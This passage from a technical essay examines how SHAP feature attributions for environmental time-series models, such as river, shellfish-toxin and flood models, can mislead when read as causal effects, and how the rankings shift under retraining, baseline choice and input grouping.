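Even a perfectly accurate model can respond to extra rain differently from the river it models. Suppose each unit of rain adds 2 units of flow directly and also adds 0.5 units of soil moisture, and each unit of soil moisture adds 3 units of flow. One more unit of rain then adds 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 units of flow to the river. If a model has learned both flow coefficients (2 and 3) exactly, raising its rain input by one unit adds only 2 units to its predicted flow, because the soil moisture input stays the same. The marginal SHAP value for rain also rises by 2 for each extra unit of rain.

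The two kinds of intervention can give the same answer under strict conditions. One case is Janzing and colleagues' graph, described earlier, in which a hidden common cause reaches the outcome only through measured inputs. Suppose there are three such inputs, and let m(x₁, x₂, x₃) be the average outcome among cases with those values. The average outcome after setting the first input is

$$E[Y\mid do(X_1=x_1)]=E\bigl[m(x_1,X_2,X_3)\bigr]$$

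The average on the right is taken over X₂ and X₃ as they normally vary together. If a model has learned m, this average is also the model's marginal payoff when only x₁ is present. A marginal SHAP value would then have a causal meaning in the world. This requires three conditions that the SHAP calculation does not test. The model must have learned the true average outcome even for combinations of inputs that are rare in the record, the inputs must leave no confounding path open, and no input can be affected by another input or by the outcome.

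"Marginal SHAP" is a safer name than "interventional SHAP", which does not specify what the intervention acts on. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* describes the causal reading with a graph in which the features cause "an outcome Y". A reader who takes Y to be the toxin in a mussel could easily mistake a SHAP ranking for the result of a field experiment. Writers also use the terms inconsistently. Most treat "marginal" and "interventional" as synonyms, but *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives separate results for each.

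Janzing and colleagues also tested the two versions on linear models. They took the correct attribution to be an input's coefficient times the difference between the input's value and its average. Marginal SHAP had smaller errors, but for a linear model it equals that product by definition, so the experiments don't show which version is better.

### Impossible weather

The main objection to marginal SHAP is that it runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. Rozenfeld gives the example of a person under 16 with a driver's licence. Kratzert and colleagues' river model takes both minimum and maximum temperature, so marginal SHAP could combine a July minimum of 15 °C with a January maximum of −2 °C. If each daily reading is a separate player, the software can also combine days from different years in one window. *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models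 via K-Order Markov Approximations* (Tunyi, 2026) calls this way of filling in inputs "structurally incoherent" for time series, because each reading depends on the ones before it.

Training does not ensure that a model's outputs are sensible for such inputs. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional SHAP, argues that the model's output for implausible combinations has little practical relevance. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that if the data cover only some of the possible input combinations, someone can change the model's outputs for the others to produce the marginal SHAP values they want, without changing any prediction on the data.

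Janzing and colleagues' example demonstrates this. Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal, training could just as well have produced the model g = x₂. The table shows the SHAP values when both inputs are 1.

| Model | Marginal SHAP for x₁ and x₂ | Conditional SHAP for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| g = x₂ | 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

The two models make the same prediction in every case that can occur, so no test on real records can distinguish them. Marginal SHAP correctly identifies which column each model reads, but the model's use of that column may be an accident of training. Conditional SHAP gives both models the same scores because it depends only on predictions for cases that can occur. Neither version can help determine whether x₁, x₂ or a common cause of both affects the outcome.

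In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues describe marginal SHAP as true to the model and conditional SHAP as true to the data. They argue that the choice between them should depend on the application. An engineer checking whether a model uses a faulty sensor's readings needs the marginal version. The conditional version is more useful for finding out how informative a chloride reading is, given that salinity and conductivity carry much of the same information. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses the conditional version, and explains that conditional values reflect the information an input carries, whether or not the model's formula contains that input.

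Calling conditional SHAP "true to the data" could also mislead. The method accounts for correlations in the data, but it still explains the model's predictions, and a correlation may come from a confounder.

Conditional SHAP is also harder to compute. For every group of inputs it evaluates, the software has to estimate how the absent inputs are distributed given the present ones. Janzing and colleagues note that a standard method for this works well only with a few inputs. The shellfish model takes 35 daily values of more than a dozen variables, so an analyst would need a second model to estimate these distributions, and its errors would affect the SHAP values. *RelShap* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps the marginal approach but excludes unrealistic combinations of inputs. It needs a classifier to identify those combinations, and the explanations may depend on how good the classifier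 is.

People may also prefer an explanation for reasons unrelated to its realism. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) includes a variant that draws each absent input separately, which breaks even the correlations among absent inputs and makes impossible combinations more common. The analysts in the study still rated this variant the clearest.

### Does conditional SHAP mistake correlation for causation?

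Rozenfeld argues that conditional SHAP is unsound from a causal perspective, and rejects the compromise of choosing by application. The argument relies on a version of SHAP that uses a causal graph of the inputs. If the graph has an arrow from one input to another, this version gives the first input credit for its influence through the second. Rozenfeld proves that, with two inputs x₁ and x₂, the conditional SHAP values are exactly the average of the results for the graph with an arrow from x₁ to x₂ and the graph with the arrow reversed.

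For the model f = x₁, the arrow from x₁ to x₂ gives SHAP values of 1/2 and 0, and the reverse arrow gives 0 and 1/2. Each input's average is 1/4, as before. But x₁ and x₂ may not influence each other, for instance if both follow the season. Conditional SHAP would then be equivalent to assuming two causal effects that don't exist and averaging the results. Rozenfeld says the conclusion extends to any number of inputs, although the derivation covers only two.

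This is a strong argument against reading conditional SHAP values as causal effects. It is a weaker argument against using them at all, because someone who only wants to know what information each input carries makes no causal assumption. Rozenfeld considers the problems of marginal SHAP more practical, since they come from sparse data and poor extrapolation, and hopes to find remedies for them. However, if two variables always move together, no amount of additional data will show how the model should behave when they move separately.

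### The impossibility theorem

Marginal SHAP has another limitation, which applies even to questions about the model itself. The scores for one case may not show how the model would respond to a change in an input, such as whether a slightly higher temperature would raise or lower the prediction. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain conditions, no rule for inferring this from the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

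The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, and marginal SHAP is both. Completeness is the additivity property described earlier. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the same score as it would if its own function were the whole model.

The theorem also requires that the input can vary continuously around the case, and that some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Networks built from ReLU units can do this because the units are piecewise linear. An LSTM has smooth gates and can only approximate such shapes, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, but there is little reason to expect LSTMs to avoid the problem.

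If a model has only one input, that input's SHAP value is the model's prediction minus its average prediction over the background data. Suppose the input is temperature, the background data are three days at 0, 10 and 20 °C, and we want to explain the prediction at 10 °C. Each row of the table describes a different model.

| Response near 10 °C | Prediction at 0 °C | 9 °C | 10 °C | 11 °C | 20 °C | SHAP value at 10 °C |
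|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Flat | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Falls | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Falls | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The first three models respond differently to warming but have the same SHAP value. The last two behave identically between 9 and 11 °C but have different SHAP values because their predictions differ at 0 and 20 °C. In the last model, the SHAP value is positive even though a warmer day would lower the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues generalize this construction by proving that a model can be built with any combination of local behaviour and SHAP value.

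"Random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Suppose a user must decide between two hypotheses about the model's local behaviour. The rule's specificity is its probability of accepting the first hypothesis when that one is true, and its sensitivity is its probability of accepting the second when that one is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. The theorem states that

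$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

so the two can never add up to more than 1, which the coin already achieves. This limits what a user can guarantee without knowing more about the model. It doesn't mean that half of all conclusions from SHAP values are wrong.

SHAP can also perform poorly on average. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for a simple family of one-input curves, the sign of the SHAP value fails to match the direction of the model's response at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used SHAP values to judge whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not on images. None of the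 datasets was an environmental time series, so these results are only indirect evidence about models like the shellfish LSTM.

SHAP values still divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction exactly among the inputs, and a defender could argue that they were never meant to measure a local slope. The theorem also doesn't apply when the user knows the model is simple. In a linear model, for instance, the SHAP value is the coefficient times the input's distance from its average, so the coefficient is easy to recover.

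The theorem also concerns the scores for a single case. The models in its proof are sums of one-input functions, so plotting marginal SHAP values against each input over many cases would show the shape of each function. In the third row of the table, the SHAP value is 1 at 9 °C and −1 at 11 °C, so the slope is clearly downward. Interactions between inputs make such plots harder to read, but the plots contain far more information than one score or an average of absolute scores. Bilodeau and colleagues prove their result only for marginal SHAP. They expect a similar result for conditional SHAP, but it would need a different proof.

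### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model as many times as needed to answer it. They calculate how many runs are needed to check whether a model is sensitive to an input, assuming that the output never changes by more than the input does. Suppose the user wants to know whether changing one input by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. Their formula implies that five runs at random points detect such a sensitivity at least 92 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. For ten inputs that vary together, they calculate that detecting it more than 90 per cent of the time takes about 20,000 runs, and this number grows exponentially as inputs are added.

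Many environmental questions take less computation to answer. To find out whether the shellfish model predicts more contamination in warmer water, an analyst could add 1 °C to all 35 days of water temperature for each of the 144 samples from 2023. This would take 288 model runs, one with and one without the change for each sample. The results would show the direction and size of the model's response for every sample, in units a monitoring programme could use.

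This test has some of the same limitations as marginal SHAP. Air temperature would stay the same while the water warmed, and that combination might be unusual. Still, a change of 1 °C is much closer to the recorded data than a January reading inserted into July. Even a carefully designed test measures how the model relies on its inputs, and the sea might respond differently.

### Causal claims at the level of the model

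The developers of some recent time-series methods call their explanations causal. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *SHAPEX* that their method, ShapeX, can "reveal causal relationships instead of just correlations". It explains models that classify a single time series, such as a recording of the heart's electrical activity (an electrocardiogram, or ECG). ShapeX first learns short characteristic patterns, called shapelets, and finds the segments of the series that match them. It then hides segments by replacing them with straight lines and calculates each segment's Shapley value from the changes in the model's output.

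The causal claim rests on a proposition that each Shapley value equals a "model-level" conditional average treatment effect. In medicine, a conditional average treatment effect is the average difference a treatment makes for patients of a given kind. Here the treatment is keeping a segment instead of hiding it, the outcome is the model's prediction, and the context is the set of other segments that remain. The effect is defined as the average difference between the model's outputs with and without the segment, and the Shapley value is the same average. The usual requirements for causal inference hold because the software controls which segments are hidden.

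The proposition is correct, but it follows almost entirely from the definitions. The same proof would work for segments of equal length or any other division of the series, so it does not show that shapelets have a special causal status. ShapeX evaluates only some combinations of segments to save time, and Huang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result an approximation. They also state that the effect is on the model's prediction, not the true outcome.

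With an LSTM as the classifier, ShapeX scored 0.72 out of 1 at locating the segments of ECG recordings that experts had marked as important, compared with 0.65 for the next-best method. This is good evidence that it finds the relevant part of the recording. But an irregular trace is a sign of a heart condition, not its cause. Hiding part of the trace doesn't affect the patient's heart, even though it may change the classifier's diagnosis.

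Tunyi's method, KARMA, applies to forecasting models with several variables and is more explicit about this distinction. It first finds how many recent time steps the model needs by replacing the older ones and checking that the predictions barely change. It then sorts each variable's values into a few bins and estimates the probability of each possible forecast for every recent history that occurs in the data. The resulting table is a simplified stand-in for the model. KARMA changes one past value at a time in the table and draws an arrow to a forecast variable if the probabilities shift by more than a set threshold.

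The arrows form what Tunyi calls the model-induced causal graph, which is distinct from the graph of the process that generated the data. Any spurious correlations the model has learned will appear in its graph. Tunyi considers this correct for an explanation of a model.

Tunyi's main theorem assumes that a past value has zero influence in the table exactly when the graph separates it from the forecast, given all the other variables. Under this assumption, the graph matches the dependences in the table, and an arrow is present exactly when changing the past value changes the forecast probabilities. These first two parts of the theorem concern the simplified stand-in. The third part extends them to the world if the model has also learned the true structure of the process that generated the data. An environmental scientist needs to know whether the model has learned this structure, and accurate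 forecasts aren't enough to establish that.

Tunyi applied KARMA to a neural network trained on weather and fine-particle pollution in Beijing. Dew point ranked as the most important variable, while several wind-direction and precipitation variables received "certified-zero" scores, meaning that changing those inputs shifted the forecasts by less than the threshold. These scores don't show that wind and rain have no effect on Beijing's air. The ranking also isn't specific to pollution, because KARMA adds up each variable's influence on the forecasts of all eleven variables, and the strongest influence between two different variables was dew point's effect on the temperature forecast.

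Tunyi suggests auditing a model by comparing its graph with one that a causal-discovery algorithm estimates from the raw data. Disagreement would be a useful warning that the model may have learned something false. Agreement is weaker evidence, because an unrecorded confounder could put the same false arrow in both.

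## How the values change when the analysis is repeated

A SHAP ranking may change when someone retrains a neural network or draws a new sample of background days, even though the effect of rain on a river does not. Researchers can therefore test a ranking on existing observations by repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices and checking how much of the ranking stays the same. Sequence models involve more of these choices than other models, beginning with what to count as one input.

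### Days, segments and whole variables

The shellfish model receives 35 daily values of each variable. An analyst can treat each value as a separate player, called a cell because it fills one cell in a table of days and variables. The analyst can also treat a segment of several days, or a variable's whole history, as one player.

Suppose a linear model predicts the amount of algae in a bay from three days of wind and rain. Wind on the first day raises the prediction, perhaps because it stirs up nutrients, and wind on the third day lowers it, perhaps because it scatters the algae. The model's weights for wind on the three days are 3, 1 and −3, and its weight for rain is 1 on each day. In the case we want to explain, wind was 2, 1 and 2 units above average, and rain was 1 unit above average each day. Each SHAP value is the weight times the difference from the average.

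| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | +6 | +1 | −6 | +1 | 13 |
| Rain | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | 3 |

Rain ranks above wind if the analyst adds up the daily SHAP values, but wind ranks far above rain if the analyst takes absolute values before adding. Treating each variable's whole history as one player gives the same result as adding up the daily values, because this model is linear. In a model with interactions, treating the history as one player could give a third result.

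Both rankings describe the model correctly. The windy spell as a whole hardly changed the prediction, but the prediction depends strongly on when the wind blows. Wind had two large effects on the prediction in opposite directions, and these nearly cancel when summed, so someone who saw only the sums might conclude that wind and algae were unrelated in the model.

Neighbouring days cause a different problem because they carry much of the same information. Tuesday's water temperature is usually close to Wednesday's, so one network might rely mostly on Tuesday's value and another on Wednesday's, and both could predict equally well. A peak in the attributions four days before a toxin sample is therefore weak evidence that the toxin takes four days to build up. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Hughes, 2026) contrasts attributions from LSTM models of plant productivity with a check on such delays,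 distributed-lag models, in which the researcher specifies a hypothesis about delayed effects beforehand.

Many forecasting models also receive past values of the outcome, which can reduce the SHAP values of earlier causes. Suppose a river's flow each day is 0.9 times the previous day's flow plus that day's rain. Ten units of rain still add 6.6 units to the flow four days later. A model that has learned this rule exactly uses only yesterday's flow and today's rain, so marginal SHAP gives rain from four days ago a score of zero. Yesterday's flow is a mediator between that older rain and today's flow. If the analyst retrains the model for the same river without yesterday's flow as an input, the older rain becomes important.

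### From TimeSHAP to TempShap

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020), an early method for sequences, extended KernelSHAP to recurrent networks such as LSTMs and calculated scores for variables, time steps and individual cells. Bento and colleagues applied it to a model that detects bank account takeovers. Older events had so little influence on the cases the model flagged that they could cut those sequences to 10 per cent of their length. The client's age scored notably high, and a follow-up check showed that the model raised more false alarms for older clients. This was a good use of SHAP because the question was about the model's behaviour.

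*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) treats every cell, meaning one variable at one time step, as a player and uses the prediction's accuracy, instead of the prediction itself, as the payoff. One of its datasets contains hourly records of 14 weather variables from Jena, Germany. The model uses 24 hours of each variable to forecast temperature over the next 24, so there are 336 cells. TempShap first replaces all of them with their averages from the training data. It then restores the real values one at a time in random order and records the change in the forecast's squared error at each step. It repeats this in reverse order, then averages each cell's contributions over many pairs of orders. For a linear model, a single pair gives exact values.

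Suppose the true temperature was 10 °C, and restoring a cell moves the forecast from 6 to 9 °C. The squared error falls from 16 to 1, so the cell is credited with 15 for that step. If the forecast moved to 15 °C instead, the squared error would rise to 25 and the credit would be −9. Ordinary SHAP would give positive scores in both cases because the prediction rose. TempShap's scores are closer to evidence that an input helps prediction, but the method still tests inputs by overwriting them in an already trained model. It also needs the true outcome, so analysts can use it only in retrospect.

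In a simulated test, one input mattered only 8 to 11 steps into the window and another only 16 to 19 steps in. TempShap placed the centres of their influence at 9.7 and 17.0, close to the true 9.5 and 17.5. Methods that assign SHAP values to whole variables or blocks of time could not locate both signals.

The choice of players also affected how much credit the inputs received. Zhao and colleagues gave a model two noisy copies of the same signal and measured how much its accuracy fell when they masked both. When they masked one copy at a time, the two losses added up to only half the loss from masking both, because the model could still use the other copy. TempShap credited the pair with 104 per cent of the loss from masking both. When each variable's whole history was one player, exact Shapley values credited the pair with 347 per cent, and the figure varied widely between training runs.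 A share can exceed 100 per cent because Shapley's formula fixes only the total across all players, not how much any two of them receive.

On real data, the top-ranked inputs were excellent for forecasting but were not plausible causes, because they were mostly restatements of the outcome. In all three types of model tested, past oil temperature ranked first for predicting the temperature of an electrical transformer's oil, and the past exchange rate ranked first for predicting an exchange rate. For air temperature in Jena, an LSTM and a transformer network relied most on potential temperature, which is air temperature adjusted to a standard pressure. A simpler linear model, the most accurate of the three, relied most on air density, which largely follows temperature.

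Zhao and colleagues also tested whether TempShap ranks cells better than masking them one at a time does. They deleted cells in ranked order and measured how quickly the forecasts got worse. TempShap did better in 26 of 27 runs when they replaced deleted cells with averages, as TempShap itself does, but in only 11 of 27 when they used values consistent with the remaining cells. Other changes mattered less. Using marginal draws instead of averages shifted the estimated timing by at most 1.4 steps, and using the prediction as the payoff changed the top-ranked variable in one of nine models.

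### Approximations and background data

For a neural network, analysts also have to choose an approximation method. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) describes several.

| Method | How it estimates SHAP values |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Runs the model with many groups of inputs present and fits a weighted linear regression to the results |
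| DeepSHAP | Traces the difference from a background case back through the network with fixed rules, then averages over background cases |
| Expected gradients | Averages the model's slopes at random points between the case and background cases |

With enough runs, KernelSHAP approaches the exact values for its chosen payoff. Expected gradients may settle on something else. Its formula is

$$\phi_i=E_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\right]$$

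where x′ is a random background case and α is a random number between 0 and 1. For the earlier example, f = 2a + b + ab, with a reference of 0, this gives 2.5 and 1.5, the same as SHAP. For f = a²b with a = b = 1, however, SHAP gives each input 1/2, while expected gradients gives 2/3 to a and 1/3 to b. More sampling will not close that gap, because the two methods divide the interaction differently.

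The difference is often small. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) cites earlier regression studies in which SHAP-based methods and Integrated Gradients, the version of expected gradients with a single reference, gave almost identical results from the same baseline. It also describes a comparison of DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients in which attributions varied greatly with the baseline. An analyst who checks a ranking by switching methods but keeping the same baseline may therefore be testing the less important choice.

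A good baseline is hard to find for time series. Hertel and colleagues point out that if the reference is an ordinary working day, the holiday input gets a SHAP value of zero on every other ordinary working day. The day of the week has no neutral sequence, since seven Mondays in a row never happen. Drawing values from background data avoids relying on a single arbitrary reference but takes far more computation. Their electricity model has 2,184 hourly inputs, and explaining one forecast with ten random orderings of the inputs, each run forwards and backwards, and 100 background samples would take 4,368,000 model runs. Treating the inputs as 13 groups reduces this to 26,000.

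A small background sample adds random error to SHAP values. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger samples gave more stable values and rankings, and recommends using as much of the training data as possible. The study used only one dataset and one model, but sampling theory would also predict more stable results from larger samples. The number of cases an analyst explains may matter less. In tests reported in *φ-Table*, rankings based on as few as 50 cases were close to those based on up to 600.

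Adding background cases reduces sampling error, but the analyst still has to choose which cases belong in the background. For the shellfish model, large samples from the whole year and from June alone could each give very stable results but rank sunrise differently.

### Retraining the same model

Neural networks usually start from random weights and process the training data in random order, so two runs with the same data and settings can produce different models. To measure how much this affects importance scores, Hertel and colleagues trained each model five times. They expressed each variable's importance as a percentage of the total and calculated the standard deviation of that percentage across the five runs. They then averaged these standard deviations over the variables and called the result instability.

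The first three rows of the table are explanations of the same type of transformer network. PermutationSHAP adds inputs in random orders, and WindowSHAP does so with groups of time steps. The last row is SHAPformer, the researchers' own model. During training, they hide random groups of inputs so that the model learns to predict without them. Its SHAP values therefore need no stand-ins. The error column shows how far the importance percentages were, on simulated data, from those of the process that generated the data.

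| Explanation | Error, simulated data | Instability, electricity demand | Instability, electricity price |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 11.1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| PermutationSHAP | 8.0 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| WindowSHAP | 5.4 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| SHAPformer | 1.6 | 1.60 | 1.82 |

An instability of 1.6 percentage points would not change the rank of a variable that scored far above the others, but it could reorder month, temperature and holidays, which had similar scores in SHAPformer's explanation of electricity demand.

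SHAPformer was the least stable of the four methods and also the most accurate on the simulated data. KernelSHAP's scores were much more stable, but it had the largest error. Stability and accuracy were measured on different datasets, so the table cannot show how they trade off in a single application, but it gives no reason to treat the most stable method as the most accurate.

Other studies found larger changes after retraining. In one experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility*, 50 models used the same training and test data and differed only in their random seeds. The order was still unstable for 23 per cent of the pairs of inputs. When the test data changed as well, the figure rose to 37 per cent.

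*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared the five highest-ranked inputs across 190 pairs of training runs. Its measure, the Jaccard similarity, is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of five that share three inputs score 3/7, or 0.43. A neural network averaged only 0.38, so two runs typically shared two or three of their top five inputs. Two kinds of tree-based model averaged 0.76 and 0.80. These figures may not apply to LSTMs trained on environmental time series, because the study used freight records and a different type of network. They do show that a top-five list from one trained network can be unreliable.

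Correlated inputs explain much of the instability. In Janzing and colleagues' example, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so training can produce either f = x₁ or g = x₂. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for f and x₂ first for g, so it flips when retraining produces the other model. A ranking that stays the same must either misrepresent one of the models or rank the inputs equally. In simulations from *The Attribution Impossibility*, which is named after this conflict, averaging the attributions of about 25 models reduced their variation to around 1 per cent. The average is a fairer summary of what the record supports, but it cannot show which of two interchangeable inputs affects the outcome.

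### Models with similar accuracy

A different kind of model can also rely on different inputs without losing much accuracy. On the electricity demand data, SHAPformer's typical forecast error was 265.9 megawatts and the ordinary transformer's was 263.1. SHAPformer relied most on the previous week's demand, while the transformer, according to PermutationSHAP and WindowSHAP, relied more on the hour and the day of the week. Hertel and colleagues consider both approaches reasonable, since either the calendar or the previous week's demand can reveal the usual pattern. Some of the difference could come from using different SHAP methods for the two models.

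Environmental models sometimes agree more closely, as Chen and colleagues' two groundwater models did on the leading external inputs. At one well, though, the LSTM's attributions for pumping and recharge were less steady than the transformer's and occasionally jumped.

Panigrahi, Razavi and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of the Explanatory Power of Machine Learning Models*, tested this more systematically with models of water quality in an experimental pit lake. They used sensitivity analysis, which measures how a model's output responds as its inputs vary, instead of SHAP. University of Saskatchewan's *Variogram Analysis of Response Surfaces (VARS)* describes the approach behind the group's software. A variogram compares the model's outputs at pairs of points that differ by a distance h in one input:

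$$\gamma(h)=\tfrac12\,E\bigl[(f(x+h)-f(x))^2\bigr]$$

At small h it shows how sensitive the output is to small changes, and at large h it shows the effect of broad differences, such as between winter and summer. The machine-learning version examines the model's whole response surface, including conditions between and beyond the recorded cases, so it can expose strange behaviour that SHAP values for recorded cases would miss. It also gives weight to conditions for which the model had little data, although it takes account of how the inputs are jointly distributed.

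Panigrahi and colleagues found that changing the random seed, the settings or how the data were split could change how water quality appeared to depend on the inputs. Models from different families, such as decision trees and neural networks, sometimes relied on different information despite predicting about equally well. The researchers found this variation without using SHAP, so replacing SHAP with another attribution method is unlikely to solve the problem. They recommend interpreting a collection of models instead of one.

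A model's design can produce attributions before any training. *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (2026) calculated Shapley values for rain, storm surge and tide in models of flooding in Miami-Dade County, Florida. In the three models with built-in physical structure, the 90th-percentile contribution of surge was between 6.7 and 12.5 centimetres after training, and between 5.0 and 6.3 centimetres in untrained copies. In a model without this structure, it rose from 0.05 centimetres before training to 1.2 centimetres after. The built-in physics may well be right, but an analyst who treated the whole surge contribution as learned from the data would be counting the designers' assumptions as evidence. Repeating the calculation on an untrained copy can check for this with little computation.

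### Winter floods in Britain

The choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of model. *Interpretable feature incorporation machine-learning framework for flood magnitude estimation* (Ford, Brunner and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of extreme winter floods in 134 near-natural catchments across the United Kingdom. It uses random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The results concern models given summaries of each flood and the days before it, not an LSTM reading a daily sequence. The researchers trained the forests on floods from 1969 to 2010 and tested them on floods from 2011 to 2021.

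Ford and colleagues added the inputs in groups. They began with latitude and longitude, then added the large-scale weather pattern on the day of the flood and on the three days before it. They next added catchment characteristics, then weather on the day, and finally rainfall over the preceding days. For the last version, they removed the coordinates, the weather patterns and inputs that overlapped too much with others.

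Latitude and longitude alone gave an R² of 0.66 for the whole country. Including all the groups of predictors raised R² to 0.84, and the reduced version reached 0.83. Adding the weather patterns generally didn't improve the results, even though certain low-pressure patterns were common on flood days. In most of the samples, adding the day's weather and the preceding rainfall gave the largest gains.

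Coordinates predict well even though moving a catchment to another latitude is not a meaningful intervention. The same catchments appear in the training and test periods, and two coordinates are enough to tell them apart, so a random forest can use them to learn how large each catchment's winter floods usually are. This raises the national R², which includes differences between catchments as well as differences between floods in the same catchment. Latitude therefore acts as a proxy for climate, terrain and geology, and could have a high SHAP value in any model that includes it.

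The researchers removed the coordinates for this reason. In the reduced national model, aridity had the highest average SHAP value, followed by rainfall on the day of the flood. Aridity is easier to interpret physically than coordinates, and a wet climate could lead to larger floods by keeping the ground wetter. But each catchment has one fixed aridity value, so aridity alone cannot explain why one of its floods was larger than another. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that aridity captures broad regional differences that latitude and longitude may have represented in the simpler models. Part of aridity's high rank may therefore come from these same regional differences.

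The performance scores support the same conclusion. The model for south-west England scored 0.82 when the researchers pooled its catchments, but its scores for individual catchments ranged from −0.94 to 0.69. A negative score means the model did worse than predicting the catchment's average flood every time. The scores within catchments are more relevant than the pooled score to the question of what makes one storm more damaging than the next.

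Removing overlapping inputs makes a ranking easier to read, but it also affects which inputs rank highly. The researchers dropped inputs with a variance inflation factor above 10, meaning the other inputs accounted for more than 90 per cent of their variation. They gave priority to the input that was easier to interpret physically when two overlapped this much. Dropping inputs was sensible for prediction, since accuracy hardly fell. But a removed input no longer appears in the ranking, and some of its credit can pass to the one that stayed, even if the removed input was the cause.

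The order in which researchers add groups also matters. For example, catchment characteristics add less to a model that can already identify each catchment by its coordinates. *Identifying Trustworthiness Challenges in Deep Learning Models for Continental-Scale Water Quality Prediction* (2025) compared two methods that don't depend on a fixed order. One removed a single group from the full model, and the other averaged a group's contribution over every combination of the other groups. Removing rainfall chemistry or vegetation made no significant difference for most water-quality variables other than nitrate, but averaging showed significant contributions for many of them. Removal tests whether a programme that already has the other data needs the group, while averaging gives the group some credit for information it shares with others. Neither method isolates the effect of changing rainfall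 chemistry or vegetation in a catchment.

Regional models ranked the predictors of floods differently. The previous day's rainfall ranked higher in the south-west and north-west of England, while fixed characteristics such as area, elevation and the share of flow from groundwater ranked higher in parts of the south and east. Some of this variation may reflect real regional differences rather than instability, because chalk landscapes store rain underground, which could make its effect on floods smaller or slower. But the model for central and eastern England scored only 0.33, so its ranking is weak evidence for that explanation.

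Ford writes more broadly in *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods*, a post on the European Geosciences Union's blog, that the most important inputs could change with the model setup, the other predictors, the spatial scale or the method of interpretation. Ford concludes that importance scores are evidence about a model under a particular setup, not a definitive ranking of real flood drivers. The journal article likewise says that SHAP values represent associations, although it often calls the inputs "drivers".

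### Testing a model before explaining it

In *How much X is in XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence), Maier, Taghikhah and colleagues (2024) argue that hydrologists have been concentrating on the wrong problem. In their view, a better explanation has little scientific value if the relationships in the model don't reflect how water behaves. Researchers who pursue accuracy above all else often end up with thousands or millions of poorly determined parameters, so many different models can fit the same record. Maier and colleagues say researchers should first develop models that reliably capture the relationships in the data, and only then explain them.

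In the University of Adelaide's *XAI benefits to hydrological modelling obscured by hype* (2024), Maier describes a model built on a large dataset that predicted a creek's flow very well, but in which rainfall contributed negatively to the flow. An accurate explanation of this model would be that rain reduces streamflow.

Explanations can be part of the test, which is a reasonable objection to testing first and explaining later. SHAP can reveal faults such as a negative contribution from rainfall, just as *TimeSHAP*'s scores for age led to the discovery of unequal false alarms. Maier and colleagues' argument is stronger when researchers use SHAP to learn something new about the environment. They then need separate grounds for trusting the model's relationships, such as whether its responses obey known hydrological principles.

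### Stable but confounded

If water temperature ranks first after one training run and sunshine ranks first after the next, with equally accurate predictions, neither ranking can support the claim that the top variable matters more in the sea. Both variables might still be causes, but the analyst can't separate their contributions with this record and model. An analyst who trained the model only once would not have discovered this.

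A SHAP ranking that persists through retraining, a larger background sample and a change of architecture is less likely to be an artifact of how it was computed. *φ-Table* draws a similarly narrow conclusion from its own sampling tests. One of its datasets had a stable SHAP ranking, but the statistical summary based on that ranking matched the model less closely than for several other datasets.

Confounding can bias SHAP values in the same way each time the analysis is repeated. In the simulation of clouds and sunlight, every well-trained model with cloud as its only input will give almost the same misleading SHAP values, whatever its seed or architecture. Collecting more days of data will make those values more precise, but they will still be wrong about the effect of cloud. Sunrise would probably rank high in most retrained versions of the shellfish model, whether or not light affects the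 toxin.

Repeating an analysis under different environmental conditions can reveal more than retraining the model. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026) compared model explanations between years of field trials. For 2024, the top-five lists for interactions between plant variety and environment had no entries in common, but the results could not show why the explanations differed.

Researchers can learn more by choosing conditions in which a suspected confounder behaves differently. In Zeeland, low chloride may predict the toxin only because fresh water from upstream brings nutrients. Researchers could test this by training the model separately on beds where upstream water dilutes the salt and on beds where rain does most of the diluting. If low chloride raised the predicted risk only in the first group, that would support the nutrient explanation. If it raised the risk equally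 in both groups, the nutrient explanation would be less likely, although the season could still confound the result.

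## Simulated data in which the true causes are known

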